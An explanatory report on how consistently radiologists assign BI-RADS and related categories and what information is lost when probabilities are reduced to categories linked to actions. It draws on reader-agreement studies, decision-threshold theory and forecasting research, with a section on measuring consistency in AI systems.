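Disagreement about the exact category may not matter much if radiologists agree on what to do. *Experiences with a self-test for Dutch breast screening radiologists* (2014) seems to support this. Its 110 radiologists read 60 screening mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer. They agreed more on whether to recall the woman (kappa 0.77) than on the BI-RADS category (kappa 0.45).

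However, the two figures aren't independent. According to *Breast magnetic resonance imaging as a problem solving tool in women recalled*, Dutch screening radiologists recall women in categories 0, 4 and 5, don't recall those in categories 1 and 2, and don't use category 3. If one radiologist chooses category 4 and another chooses category 5, they disagree about the category but agree about recall. The recall decision therefore merges the BI-RADS categories into two, and as in the example above, merging can raise kappa without changing the readers' answers.

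The test set also favoured a high kappa for recall because a third of its cases were cancers. The radiologists correctly recalled about 91% of the cancers and correctly passed about 94% of the other cases. If two readers with that accuracy made their mistakes independently, their kappa on this set would be about 0.71, close to the study's 0.77. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, the same calculation gives about 0.08. The real value would be higher because radiologists tend to be misled by the same harmless shadows, but the study's 0.77 can't be assumed to apply to ordinary screening.

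An earlier American study found much less agreement about what to do. Berg, Campassi and Langenberg (2000) asked five experienced mammographers, none with specific training in BI-RADS, to assess 86 mammograms after further imaging. Kappa for the final category was 0.37. Even after the researchers merged the categories into two groups, immediate action (0, 4 and 5) and follow-up (1, 2 and 3), all five mammographers agreed on only 47 of the 86 cases, or 55%.

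Unanimity among five people is a strict standard, though. If each mammographer independently made the usual choice 89% of the time, all five would agree on about 56% of cases, while any given pair would agree on about 80%. When the mammographers reread some of the images two months later, they repeated their own decisions 85% of the time. Much of the disagreement between mammographers may therefore be the same inconsistency that each one shows when rereading an image.

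Radiologists agree more often on an action than on a category, partly because there are fewer actions to choose from. Agreement on the action matters more to the patient, since categories 4 and 5, for example, both lead to a biopsy. But the higher agreement doesn't show that attaching an action to a category makes radiologists more consistent. To test that, researchers would have to give some radiologists the categories with the actions and others the same categories without them.

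### Finer categories and newer terms

The subdivisions of category 4 are especially hard to apply consistently. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* (2013), Elverici, Zengin and colleagues had two radiologists, with 10 and 14 years of breast imaging experience, categorize ultrasound images of 245 breast lesions. Each read all the images again two months later.

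| Category | Kappa between the two radiologists | Kappa for first radiologist, reading twice | Kappa for second radiologist, reading twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 4, undivided | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 4A | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 4B | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 4C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Each radiologist was fairly consistent, but the two set the boundaries between categories in different places. One might regularly put a finding in 4A that the other regularly put in 4B. Training or feedback could in principle correct a steady difference like this, but would do less to prevent lapses of attention. Category 4B, which sits between 4A and 4C, had the lowest agreement in all three columns.

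The study set was hard because every lesion had been suspicious enough for a surgical biopsy and the radiologists saw only still images. Elverici and colleagues list five earlier ultrasound studies in which kappa for the final category ranged from 0.28 to 0.53, and they attribute two of the higher values to study design. One study, with a kappa of 0.49, didn't subdivide category 4. Another, with a kappa of 0.52, had 83 of its 88 patients in categories 1 to 3, so few cases required difficult choices.

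The kappa of 0.28 comes from *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (2006), in which five radiologists categorized 94 lesions from mammograms and ultrasound scans. The paper describes agreement on the new terminology as good, which fits some of the ultrasound descriptors (0.69 for lesion boundary) much better than the final category. The share of cancers still rose at each step from 4A to 5, so the subcategories were informative on average even though radiologists often disagreed about which cases belonged in them.

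New descriptors show a similar pattern. In 2022, the American College of Radiology published a vocabulary for contrast-enhanced mammography, which uses an injected dye to reveal areas with a rich blood supply. Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon*, had three radiologists apply the vocabulary to 462 lesions. Kappa was 0.57 for the margins of masses, a familiar feature, but 0.39 for how enhancement spreads when there is no distinct mass. It was zero for one option, "multiple regions", which only two of the radiologists used, and they used it for different cases.

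For the BI-RADS category, kappa was 0.42 when the three radiologists saw only the ordinary images and 0.36 when they also saw the contrast images. Yet each radiologist caught more cancers with the contrast images, 88–91% compared with 74–78%. Better evidence can therefore improve accuracy while agreement falls. Zarcaro and colleagues conclude that the low agreement didn't affect diagnostic performance, but this is true mainly of the cancers. With the contrast images, one radiologist put 20% of the benign lesions in a category that calls for biopsy, and another put 48% there.

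### Agreement with and without a standard vocabulary

Participants in both breast training studies used BI-RADS categories before and after the training, so the studies don't show whether the vocabulary itself raises agreement. Any gain came from the teaching or, in the one-day course, possibly from seeing the slides again. The evidence shows that training can raise agreement, at least among generalists and new screening radiologists.

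To isolate the vocabulary's effect, researchers would need a group of radiologists who read the same images and reported them in free text. Elmore and colleagues (1994) provide a rough baseline for mammography. They had ten radiologists interpret 150 mammograms from 1987, before BI-RADS existed. One radiologist recommended an immediate work-up for 11% of the women without cancer, and another for 65%. The median kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.47, higher than the 0.37 that Berg and colleagues later found with BI-RADS.

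This doesn't mean that BI-RADS reduced agreement, because the studies used different images and readers, and Elmore's figure is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and so tends to be higher. Elmore's figure also isn't a baseline for free-text reporting. A weighted kappa requires an ordered scale, so the radiologists in that study must already have been choosing from one.

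The closest comparison of agreement with and without a scheme comes from thyroid ultrasound. TI-RADS, the thyroid counterpart of BI-RADS, assigns points to the visible features of a nodule (a small lump) and uses the total and the nodule's size to recommend for or against biopsy. Hoang, Middleton and colleagues (2018), in *Interobserver Variability of Sonographic Features Used in the American College of Radiology…*, asked eight radiologists to assess 100 nodules. Agreement on whether to biopsy rose from a kappa of 0.22 when the radiologists followed their own practice to 0.51 when they used the TI-RADS rules.

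Despite this apparently large improvement, the kappas and biopsy rates imply that any two radiologists agreed on about 75% of the nodules without TI-RADS and about 76% with it. In what appears to be the same set of readings, the radiologists recommended biopsy for an average of 80 of the 100 nodules by their own practice and 57 with TI-RADS, according to the American Thyroid Association's *Clinical Thyroidology for the Public*. At those rates, two radiologists would agree by chance on 68% of the nodules without TI-RADS and 51% with it.

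A patient who asked for a second opinion would therefore have been about as likely to hear conflicting advice with TI-RADS as without it. But radiologists using TI-RADS more often picked out the same nodules for biopsy, whereas without it they agreed largely because they recommended biopsy for most nodules. This gain can't be credited to standard words alone, because TI-RADS also includes the rules for combining features and the linked recommendation.

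*Diagnostic utility of a Likert scale* compared two ways of scoring prostate MRI scans without changing the report format. Radiologists judged whether a cancer had spread beyond the prostate, and their agreement was similar whether they scored their overall impression (kappa 0.52) or followed published European criteria (kappa 0.55). Revising the criteria may not help much either, since a meta-analysis, *Inter-reader agreement of the prostate imaging reporting and data system version v2.1*, found no significant improvement in agreement over the previous version of PI-RADS.

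Some studies compare structured reports with free text, but they measure something other than agreement on likelihood. Vargas (2015), in *US perspective*, describes a study of heart scans in which radiologists agreed better on the number of narrowed arteries when software made them name each one. That result supports using a checklist, which keeps a reader from skipping an artery. In *Structured reporting enhances diagnostic quality in periapical dental radiographs*, kappa between two dentists was 0.38 for narrative reports and 0.95 for structured ones, but they were rating the quality of the reports, not diagnosing teeth.

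### The equivalent test for an AI system

For an AI system, the equivalent of reader agreement is whether a case gets the same category when the question is repeated, reworded, or given to a different model. Kappa alone would be a poor summary of any of these comparisons. If a system labels every answer "likely", its agreement across repeated runs is 100%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A developer would also need to publish the percentage agreement and how often the system used each category.

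Running an AI system repeatedly on the same case is like having one radiologist read the same image twice. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce "likely" on one run and "very likely" on the next. The two ultrasound readers' agreement with their own earlier readings, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.83, is a rough human benchmark. An image classifier normally gives identical results for identical files, so it would be perfectly consistent even if its categories were wrong.

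Rewording a question to an AI system resembles taking a second mammogram of the same breast a few minutes later. The reader studies have no exact counterpart, because the radiologists saw the same images both times. If a system answers "Is this contract enforceable?" with "likely" and "Would a court uphold this contract?" with "roughly even chance", the difference comes from the wording, and a user who asks only once can't notice it.

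Comparing different models is like comparing different radiologists, but agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right, because models trained on much of the same material can make the same mistakes. Agreement between a model and people calls for the same caution. In *Prospective assessment of breast lesions AI classification model*, a program assigned BI-RADS categories to 292 breast lesions on ultrasound. Its kappa was 0.82 with experienced radiologists and 0.60 with junior ones. It matched the experienced group on 80–84% of the lesions in each of the three subdivisions of category 4, where human readers often disagree.

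A program can closely match one group of radiologists and still differ from another. *The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS)*, an analysis of Dutch screening, found significant differences in how screening units assigned categories. *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy* reviews research in which the chance of a prostate MRI score of 4 or 5 varied twofold between centres. A system trained on one hospital's categories may therefore also learn that hospital's particular thresholds for assigning them.

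## What is lost and kept when a probability becomes a category

Even if radiologists always agreed on a finding's category, the category would contain less information than a probability. For example, findings with a 3% and an 8% chance of cancer are both 4A. This may not matter at all for a single decision if everyone weighs the consequences the same way. It does matter when users weigh them differently, or when someone uses the category in another calculation.

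### Deriving the action threshold

An action threshold is the probability above which one action is better than its alternative, so a choice between two actions needs one cut-point. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above the higher one, and test when it is in between. A choice between three actions therefore needs two cut-points.

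*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through a choice between two actions using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. It measures the harm of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 15 | 5 |
| Don't intervene | 95 | 0 |

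Intervening carries a loss of 15 even when the patient has cancer, because some patients do badly despite early detection. The loss of 5 represents complications from unnecessary surgery.

If the probability of cancer is p, the average loss from intervening is 15p + 5(1 − p), and the average loss from not intervening is 95p. The two are equal when p is 5/85, or about 6%. Above that, intervening is better.

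*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula, which depends only on B, the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H, the harm of treating someone who doesn't.

threshold = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

For the ovarian tumours, B is 80 (95 − 15) and H is 5, so the benefit is 16 times the harm and the threshold is 1/17. The average gain from acting at any probability p is (B + H) × (p − threshold). A wrong decision therefore loses almost nothing on average when p is close to the threshold, and more the further p is from it.

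Suppose a hospital's doctors intervene when a patient's risk is 6% or more, and the hospital labels those patients "high risk" and all others "low risk" instead of reporting the probabilities. Patients with risks of 7% and 70% get the same label, but doctors who saw the numbers would have intervened in both cases. For this decision, the hospital loses nothing by hiding the numbers, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated.

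A poorly chosen cut-point can cause a model to miss more cancers. A developer might choose the cut-point that produces the fewest errors, which is 31% in the ADNEX data. At that cut-point the model flags 88% of cancers, compared with 98% at a cut-point of 6%. It raises fewer false alarms at 31%, but counting all errors equally treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation.

### A second user with a different threshold

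Another patient might consider an unneeded operation twice as harmful, which would make H 10 and her threshold 11%. With an 8% risk, she should decline the operation, but she can't tell from the label "high risk" whether her risk is 8% or 80%.

Age can shift the threshold too. In *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012) used 48,744 mammograms to model yearly decisions and find the biopsy threshold that would give women the most quality-adjusted years of life. They counted a biopsy at age 40 as a loss of two weeks of life, with a larger penalty for older women. The best threshold was 2%, the same as the BI-RADS cut-point, for women between 42 and 75, but 1% for younger women and 3–5% for older women. The model allowed only biopsy or another mammogram a year later, so it left out the six-month follow-up that BI-RADS recommends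 for category 3.

An example shows what the second user loses when a category replaces a probability. Suppose that 1,000 women are in category 4A, half with a 3% risk of cancer and half with an 8% risk. On average, 55 of them have cancer. One user has a threshold of 2%, which means that the benefit of a biopsy that finds cancer is 49 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. The other has a threshold of 5%, which makes the ratio 19. The table shows the net benefit of each policy, counting the harm of one unnecessary biopsy as 1.

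| Policy | Net benefit, 2% threshold | Net benefit, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy all 1,000 women | 1,750 | 100 |
| Biopsy only the 500 women at 8% | 1,500 | 300 |
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 |

The first user should choose biopsy for everyone in the category, so knowing the individual risks would not help. The second user should choose biopsy only for the women at 8%. If she knows only that the category averages 5.5%, which is above her threshold, her best policy is to biopsy everyone, and she loses two thirds of the benefit she would get if she knew the individual risks.

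Splitting the category at 5% would solve her problem, but other users would need other cut-points, and a scheme with a cut-point for everyone would amount to a scale of percentages. If the number of categories has to stay small, a designer can still choose them to limit how much they worsen decisions. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (2008) derives conditions for dividing up probabilities so that decisions worsen as little as possible on average.

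Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* studies the same problem with real weather forecasts. A user who can pay a cost C to protect against a loss L should do so when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, the user's threshold. When the forecasts were for more than a millimetre of rain in a day, five days ahead, a yes-or-no forecast gave up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast to users with a threshold of about 30%. It gave no benefit to users with thresholds below 20% or above 60%.

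Probability forecasts were worth more than the yes-or-no forecast to all users, as long as each acted at their own threshold. Some of that advantage came from better information, because the probabilities combined many runs of the weather model and the yes-or-no forecast used one. But when Richardson converted the probability forecasts to yes or no at cut-points of 20%, 50% or 80%, each cut-point again suited only some users.

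A general-purpose AI system also has users with many different thresholds, and its developer usually doesn't know what they are.

### The Brier score and the cost of rounding

Researchers can also measure the loss without knowing anyone's threshold. They usually use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

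When a category replaces well-calibrated probabilities with their average, the Brier score rises by the variance of the probabilities inside the category. Suppose half the findings in category 4C have a 55% chance of cancer and half have a 90% chance. Reporting the separate probabilities gives an expected score of 0.169. Reporting the average, 72.5%, for every finding gives 0.199, which is 18% worse.

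For the 4A women in the earlier example, merging 3% and 8% makes the Brier score only 1.2% worse, although the second user lost two thirds of her benefit. The Brier score in effect averages over users with every possible threshold. If the true probability is p and a user sees r instead, the error changes her decision only if her threshold lies between p and r. When thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and everyone has the same amount at stake, the average loss is (p − r)²/2, which is half the rise in the Brier score. The score changes little in this example because few of those users have thresholds between 3% and 8%.

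Real users often act at low probabilities. Richardson lists studies with thresholds of 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for protecting orchards and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. For users like these, or for patients deciding on a biopsy, the practical loss can be large even when the Brier score rises only slightly.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded. It used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into bins, replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores.

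The bins were chosen to match how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we judge" in effect give two bins, and low, moderate and high confidence give three. The seven terms of ICD 203, the US intelligence standard, give seven of unequal width. The table shows the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score on each question.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | ICD 203's seven bins | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
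|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding forecasts into two or three bins substantially reduced accuracy for all forecasters. Rounding to the seven ICD 203 terms reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters, but by several times as much for the best ones. A coarse scale therefore loses the most information when it is applied to the most informative sources.

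The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their original scores were very small. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to seven equal bins changes the forecast to about 7% and the score to 0.0051, nearly thirteen times as high but still close to perfect. Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The superforecasters' median losses were 1.7% with the ICD 203 bins, 10.2% with seven equal bins and 54.7% with three.

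The position of the cut-points matters as well as their number. The two schemes with seven bins differ mainly at the ends of the scale, where ICD 203's bins are only about five percentage points wide. These narrower bins reduced the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%.

Rounding probabilities close to 0 or 100% to the midpoint of one of seven equal bins slightly improved the median score for forecasters outside the top group. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. These forecasters had been overconfident, and rounding made their probabilities less extreme. Rounding might also help an overconfident AI system, but its developer could get the same correction by recalibrating the percentages, without merging cases that differ.

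In a 2017 draft of the article, Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal bins forecasters could use. For each question, they looked for the smallest number of bins at which the typical loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. The average was 6.1, but 42% of the questions needed more than seven. The average superforecaster could use 11.3. These are cautious estimates, because a real loss can be too small to detect. Forecasters with an hour's training in probability could use more bins than those without, while education and numeracy made little difference.

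The study simulates verbal forecasts, since nobody in the tournament had to choose between "likely" and "very likely". Friedman and colleagues argue that a true experiment would be hard to score, because a forecaster who says "high confidence" could mean 70% or 90%. Their method assumes that readers take each term to mean the midpoint of its official range. People tend to read such terms as closer to 50%, so the loss from using words alone is probably larger than estimated. The forecasts also covered events only about 76 days ahead on average, and the results may not apply to diagnoses.

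### When the likeliest category understates the risk

So far, the category has summarized a known probability. An AI system trained on radiologists' reports instead estimates which category a radiologist would choose. When two categories are both plausible, it may report only the more likely one. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) shows how this can make a patient's risk look lower than it is.

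In their example, a model gives a 70% chance that a reference radiologist would put a finding in category 3 and a 30% chance of category 4A. The cancer rate is 1% among findings that really belong in category 3 and 6% among those in 4A. The patient's risk is the average of the two rates, weighted by the model's probabilities:

risk = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … = (0.70 × 0.01) + (0.30 × 0.06) = 0.025

Here q is the model's probability for each category and r is the cancer rate in that category. Out of 1,000 patients with these probabilities, about 700 would be in category 3, with 7 cancers, and 300 in category 4A, with 18. Their overall risk is 2.5%, which is above the 2% ceiling for category 3 ("probably benign"), even though that is the most likely category. Category 3 is the most likely whenever its probability is above 50%, but the risk stays above 2% until that probability reaches 80%.

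Reporting only the likeliest category doesn't always change the decision. Humpherys and Jones prove that the label and the full set of probabilities lead to the same decision if

|r_c − threshold| > (1 − q_c) × (largest difference between r_c and any other category's rate)

where c is the likeliest category. The left side is how far the label's risk is from the threshold, and the right side is the furthest that the other categories could move it. With a 2% threshold, the left side in the example is 1 percentage point. The right side is 0.30 × 5, or 1.5 points, so the condition fails, and the decisions do in fact differ. If the model gave category 3 a 90% chance, the right side would be 0.5 points, and the label would be safe to use for this decision.

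The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose three categories have risks of 1%, 2% and 90%. If a model gives 70% to the first and 30% to the second, the risk is 1.3%, and both methods place it below a 2% threshold even though the condition fails. If the 30% goes to the third category instead, the label and the model's confidence in it stay the same, but the risk is 27.7%.

That pair of cases illustrates the first of two errors that Humpherys and Jones distinguish. A label omits how the rest of the probability is spread across the other categories, and a reader who sees only the label cannot recover that information. The second error is to assume that cases the model labels category 3 have the same cancer rate as cases that truly belong in category 3. The labelled group includes the model's mistakes, so its cancer rate may be higher.

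Suppose a model labels 1,000 findings as category 3, giving that category a 90% chance for half of them and a 70% chance for the other half. By the formula, the two halves have cancer risks of 1.5% and 2.5%, so the average risk is 2%. A user who looks up category 3 in the table of rates finds 1%. The developer can correct this by counting the cancers among findings with this label and publishing 2% instead. That removes four fifths of the total squared error in this example, but the user still can't tell a patient at 1.5% risk from one at 2.5%.

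The gap can be much larger outside mammography. Humpherys and Jones also describe a patient with chest discomfort whose most likely diagnosis is acid reflux, at 52%. Three dangerous conditions together account for another 30%. Patients with reflux have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, but this patient's risk, averaged over all possible diagnoses, is 5.6%.

All these numbers are hypothetical. Humpherys and Jones don't recommend moving the breast finding to category 4A, because a BI-RADS category is a radiologist's assessment of an image, not a label for any risk estimate. They also note that the margin above 2% is small, that the true risk could be anywhere from 2% to 3% if the cancer rates were off by half a percentage point, and that a decision can be wrong even when two calculations lead to it.

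Humpherys and Jones's most important assumption is that a patient's risk depends only on the true category, not on anything else in the image or records. This may well fail for borderline findings. A finding that 70% of radiologists would call category 3 and 30% would call 4A probably isn't typical of either. If such findings had a cancer rate of 1.5% when they belonged in category 3 and 3% when they belonged in 4A, the overall risk would be 1.95%, just under the ceiling. They acknowledge that when the assumption fails, their weighted average can be less accurate than a well-chosen label, even if the model is well calibrated. A developer would have to check the average against actual cancer diagnoses before relying on it.

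### The same image in a different clinic

A model's probabilities also depend on how common each category was in the population used to develop it. Suppose the breast model was developed at a hospital with nine category 3 findings for every 4A finding, and is now used at a diagnostic clinic with three category 3 findings for every two 4A findings. The odds of 4A against 3 are six times as high at the clinic (2 to 3, compared with 1 to 9).

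The standard correction multiplies the odds in the model's output by the same factor. An output of 70% for category 3 and 30% for 4A becomes 28% and 72%. The risk of cancer rises from 2.5% to 4.6%, and the most likely category changes from 3 to 4A, although the image and the model are the same.

The first row of the table is Humpherys and Jones's example, and the other two apply the same correction to more confident outputs.

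| Output, category 3 / 4A | Risk at the original hospital | Corrected output at the clinic | Risk at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 2.5% | 28% / 72% | 4.6% |
| 95% / 5% | 1.25% | 76% / 24% | 2.2% |
| 99% / 1% | 1.05% | 94% / 6% | 1.3% |

At the original hospital, all three findings would get the label "category 3". A clinic that received the probabilities could correct them and see that the first two findings are now above 2%. With only the label, it couldn't tell which of the three findings it had.

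The correction assumes that findings in each category look the same and have the same cancer rate at both sites. If doctors refer more worrying cases to the clinic, the cancer rates within the categories may be higher too, and the correction would be too small. The developer must also state what population the probabilities refer to, or the clinic won't know whether to correct them.

### Whether users need the finer differences

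One argument for categories is that people don't use fine differences in probability, so little is lost in practice by dropping them. The tournament data partly support this. The volunteers could give any whole percentage, but about three quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. Most volunteers also lost very little when their forecasts were sorted into seven well-placed bins. Radiologists often can't agree on whether a finding is 4A or 4B, so it would be hard to defend a distinction between 12% and 14% in their reports.

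Categories can also be more practical when there is no time to deliberate. Wynants and colleagues favour continuous risk estimates for counselling, but they accept that risk groups linked to recommendations make decisions easier in emergency medicine.

The reply is weaker when patients' preferences should affect the decision. *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models* considers patients who are deciding on further treatment to prevent a cancer from returning. A patient who fears cancer most might accept treatment at a 5% risk of recurrence, while one who fears the treatment might want it only above 35%. The paper criticizes a scheme whose "intermediate risk" group covers risks from 10% to 25%. Both patients could decide from that label, since the whole range is above the first threshold and below the second, but a patient with a threshold of 15% couldn't. Wynants and colleagues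 mention couples with fertility problems, who may have no threshold and simply want to know their chance of pregnancy.

Five percentage points can matter near a threshold. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* compares a model for deciding on prostate biopsies with a fixed rule based on a blood test and the size of the prostate. With a 25% threshold, the model avoided 44 more biopsies than the rule and missed no additional significant cancers. With a 30% threshold, it avoided 65 but missed six more cancers. Some patients, especially frail ones, might accept that trade, and others wouldn't. If they were given only a single category covering 20–40%, neither group could choose between the two thresholds.

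Thresholds also change over time. Wynants and colleagues describe how one set of American guidelines lowered the risk threshold for starting treatment to prevent heart disease, and a later set raised it. A hospital that had kept its patients' percentages could apply each new threshold to them without recalculating every risk, as it would have to if it had stored only "high" and "low".

To measure how often the lost information would affect a decision, Humpherys and Jones propose counting the cases in which the label and the full probabilities lead to different actions at a given threshold. A developer could do this before releasing a system because it requires no patient follow-up. If the two differ in only one case in 10,000, categories are adequate for that decision. The count doesn't show which action was correct, and the developer would have to repeat it for users with other thresholds.

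A system can also report more than a single label without listing every probability. For one fixed decision, the overall risk is enough. If a system lists only some of the possible diagnoses, it can state the total probability of those it left out. Humpherys and Jones imagine an insurer that pays for a scan of the patient with chest discomfort if the risk of death or cardiac arrest is at least 2%. Suppose the insurer sees only the two harmless diagnoses, which together have a 70% probability. If it rescales them to add up to 100%, it calculates a risk of 0.1% and refuses. If it also knows that the missing 30% belongs to conditions with risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve the scan.

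## The link between a category and an action

The BI-RADS committee decided in advance what action to recommend for each category of breast finding. Category 4, for example, comes with a recommendation for biopsy, so a doctor who reads it doesn't have to weigh the chance of cancer against the harm of the procedure. This saves work, but it also gives anyone who wants a different action a reason to change the category.

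People outside mammography have also wanted reports to tell them what to do. *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants* describes how one research programme tells volunteers about the findings on their scans. From 2005 to 2012, the programme graded the type and urgency of any follow-up on a five-point scale. Volunteers, doctors and investigators all said that people mainly needed to know when to see a doctor. In 2013 the programme switched to two standard sentences, one asking the volunteer to see a doctor about the report and the other saying there was no need. The feedback is evidence of what people wanted, but not of whether they acted differently after the change.

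### Follow-up instead of biopsy

The action paired with category 3, "probably benign", is based on long follow-up studies. In 1991 the radiologist Edward Sickles reported on 3,184 consecutive breast lesions that looked probably benign on a mammogram and that nobody could feel. The women were scheduled for four more mammograms over three years or slightly longer, instead of a biopsy. Seventeen of the lesions, or 0.5%, turned out to be cancer. In 15 of those cases, the mammogram changed before anyone could feel a lump. All 17 cancers were at stage 0 or 1, and none of the 17 women had signs of cancer when Sickles published the results.

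Immediate biopsy would have meant about 187 biopsies for each cancer found. Sickles traced the outcome of every case, including women who missed their follow-up, so dropouts can't explain the low cancer rate. The study had no comparison group that went straight to biopsy, so it can't show whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped the 17 women. Their cancers were at early stages, though, which suggests any benefit would have been small. Later studies supported the 0.5% figure, according to AuntMinnie's *Lesions 'probably benign' on breast MRI may not need biopsy*.

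The American College of Radiology cites Sickles's study and five others as evidence that follow-up is safe, but only for three kinds of finding on a mammogram: a solid mass with a well-defined edge and no calcifications, a focal asymmetry (an area of denser tissue without a matching area in the other breast), and a single group of tiny round calcifications. The College advises against using category 3 for a finding that is new or has grown, and considers the evidence weak for lumps a doctor can feel.

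Even with good data on risk, experts disagree about how soon the woman should return. *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* (Saleh, Batouty and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which 1.86% of category 3 findings proved to be cancer within two years. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites large datasets with a rate of only 0.39% over the same period, and notes that several screening programmes now allow the first follow-up to wait 12 months. A study publicized by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2020) supports keeping the six-month visit. In that study, 12% of the invasive cancers diagnosed within six months and checked for spread had reached the lymph nodes. Both cancer rates are below the 2% ceiling for category 3, so the finding stays in that category whichever interval a programme chooses.

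The action linked to a category must also be available. *Breast magnetic resonance imaging as a problem solving tool in women recalled* reports that the Dutch screening programme left out category 3 because it invites women every two years and had no way to offer a visit in between. A Dutch screening radiologist who thinks a finding is probably benign must therefore either recall the woman to a hospital now or let her wait for her next invitation.

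Dutch hospitals use category 3 after a recall but do not tie it to a fixed action. When women had an MRI scan to resolve an unclear finding, a team of specialists decided whether those in category 3 should have a biopsy or follow-up. Of the 149 women in category 3, 10 (6.7%) had cancer, more than three times the category's 2% ceiling. Automatic follow-up would have delayed the diagnosis for some of those 10.

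The action linked to a category can also become outdated while the probability range stays the same. Category 5 originally allowed for surgery without a biopsy, but surgeons now rarely skip the needle biopsy, because it helps them plan treatment. The category's main purpose today is to prevent false reassurance. If the biopsy of a category 5 lesion finds no cancer, doctors assume that the needle missed the cancer and repeat the biopsy.

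### Changing the category to get a different action

Suppose a woman has a finding with a 1% risk of cancer, but she will be working abroad for the next year, and she and her doctor agree that she should have a biopsy before she leaves. In editions of BI-RADS before 2013, category 3 ("probably benign") came with short-interval follow-up, so the radiologist had to choose between assigning the accurate category and recommending the biopsy. According to AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management* (2014), Ulrich Bick, a radiologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, recalled at a 2014 congress that radiologists who wanted to biopsy a probably benign lesion had to decide whether to raise it to category 4.

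Raising the category gets the woman her biopsy, but it also puts a false statement in her records, since category 4 means a risk above 2%. It also distorts the statistics. Suppose a practice has 100 findings in category 4A with an average cancer risk of 6%, and radiologists move 20 findings with a 1% risk into the category so that they can biopsy them. The expected cancer rate in 4A falls from 6% to about 5.2%. Bick gave no figures for how often radiologists raised a category to get a biopsy.

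The opposite temptation is to choose category 3 to postpone a decision. *BI-RADS 3* (Lee, Talati and colleagues, 2018) warns that radiologists often overuse the category when they aren't sure what to do with a finding. It describes a study of screening ultrasound in which radiologists had put 14.6% of examinations in category 3. When the researchers reread the scans using the criteria from a large trial, they moved 213 patients down to "benign", which spared them a follow-up visit they didn't need, and 12 up to "suspicious", which called for a biopsy that waiting would have delayed. The study doesn't show why the original radiologists chose category 3, and some may simply have misjudged the images.

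### How often the recommendation matched the category

In the 1990s many radiologists didn't use the official pairing of category and action, even when nothing prevented them. *Improving the concordance of mammography assessment and management recommendations*, by Geller, Ichikawa and colleagues, covers about 2.5 million screening and 194,000 diagnostic mammograms from 1996 to 2001. It compares reports from before and after April 28, 1999, when the final US federal rules on mammography quality took effect.

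| Category and recommendation | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Category 3 at screening, with short-interval follow-up (matches) | 51% (1996) | 76% (2001) |
| Category 4 at screening, with additional imaging (doesn't match) | 41% (1996) | 15% (2001) |
| Category 0 at diagnostic mammography, with a matching recommendation | 65% (before the rules) | 81% (after the rules) |

In 1996, only half of "probably benign" screening reports included the standard recommendation. Many category 4 reports recommended more imaging, which is the action for category 0. Such a report leaves the doctor unsure whether the radiologist suspects cancer or needs another view.

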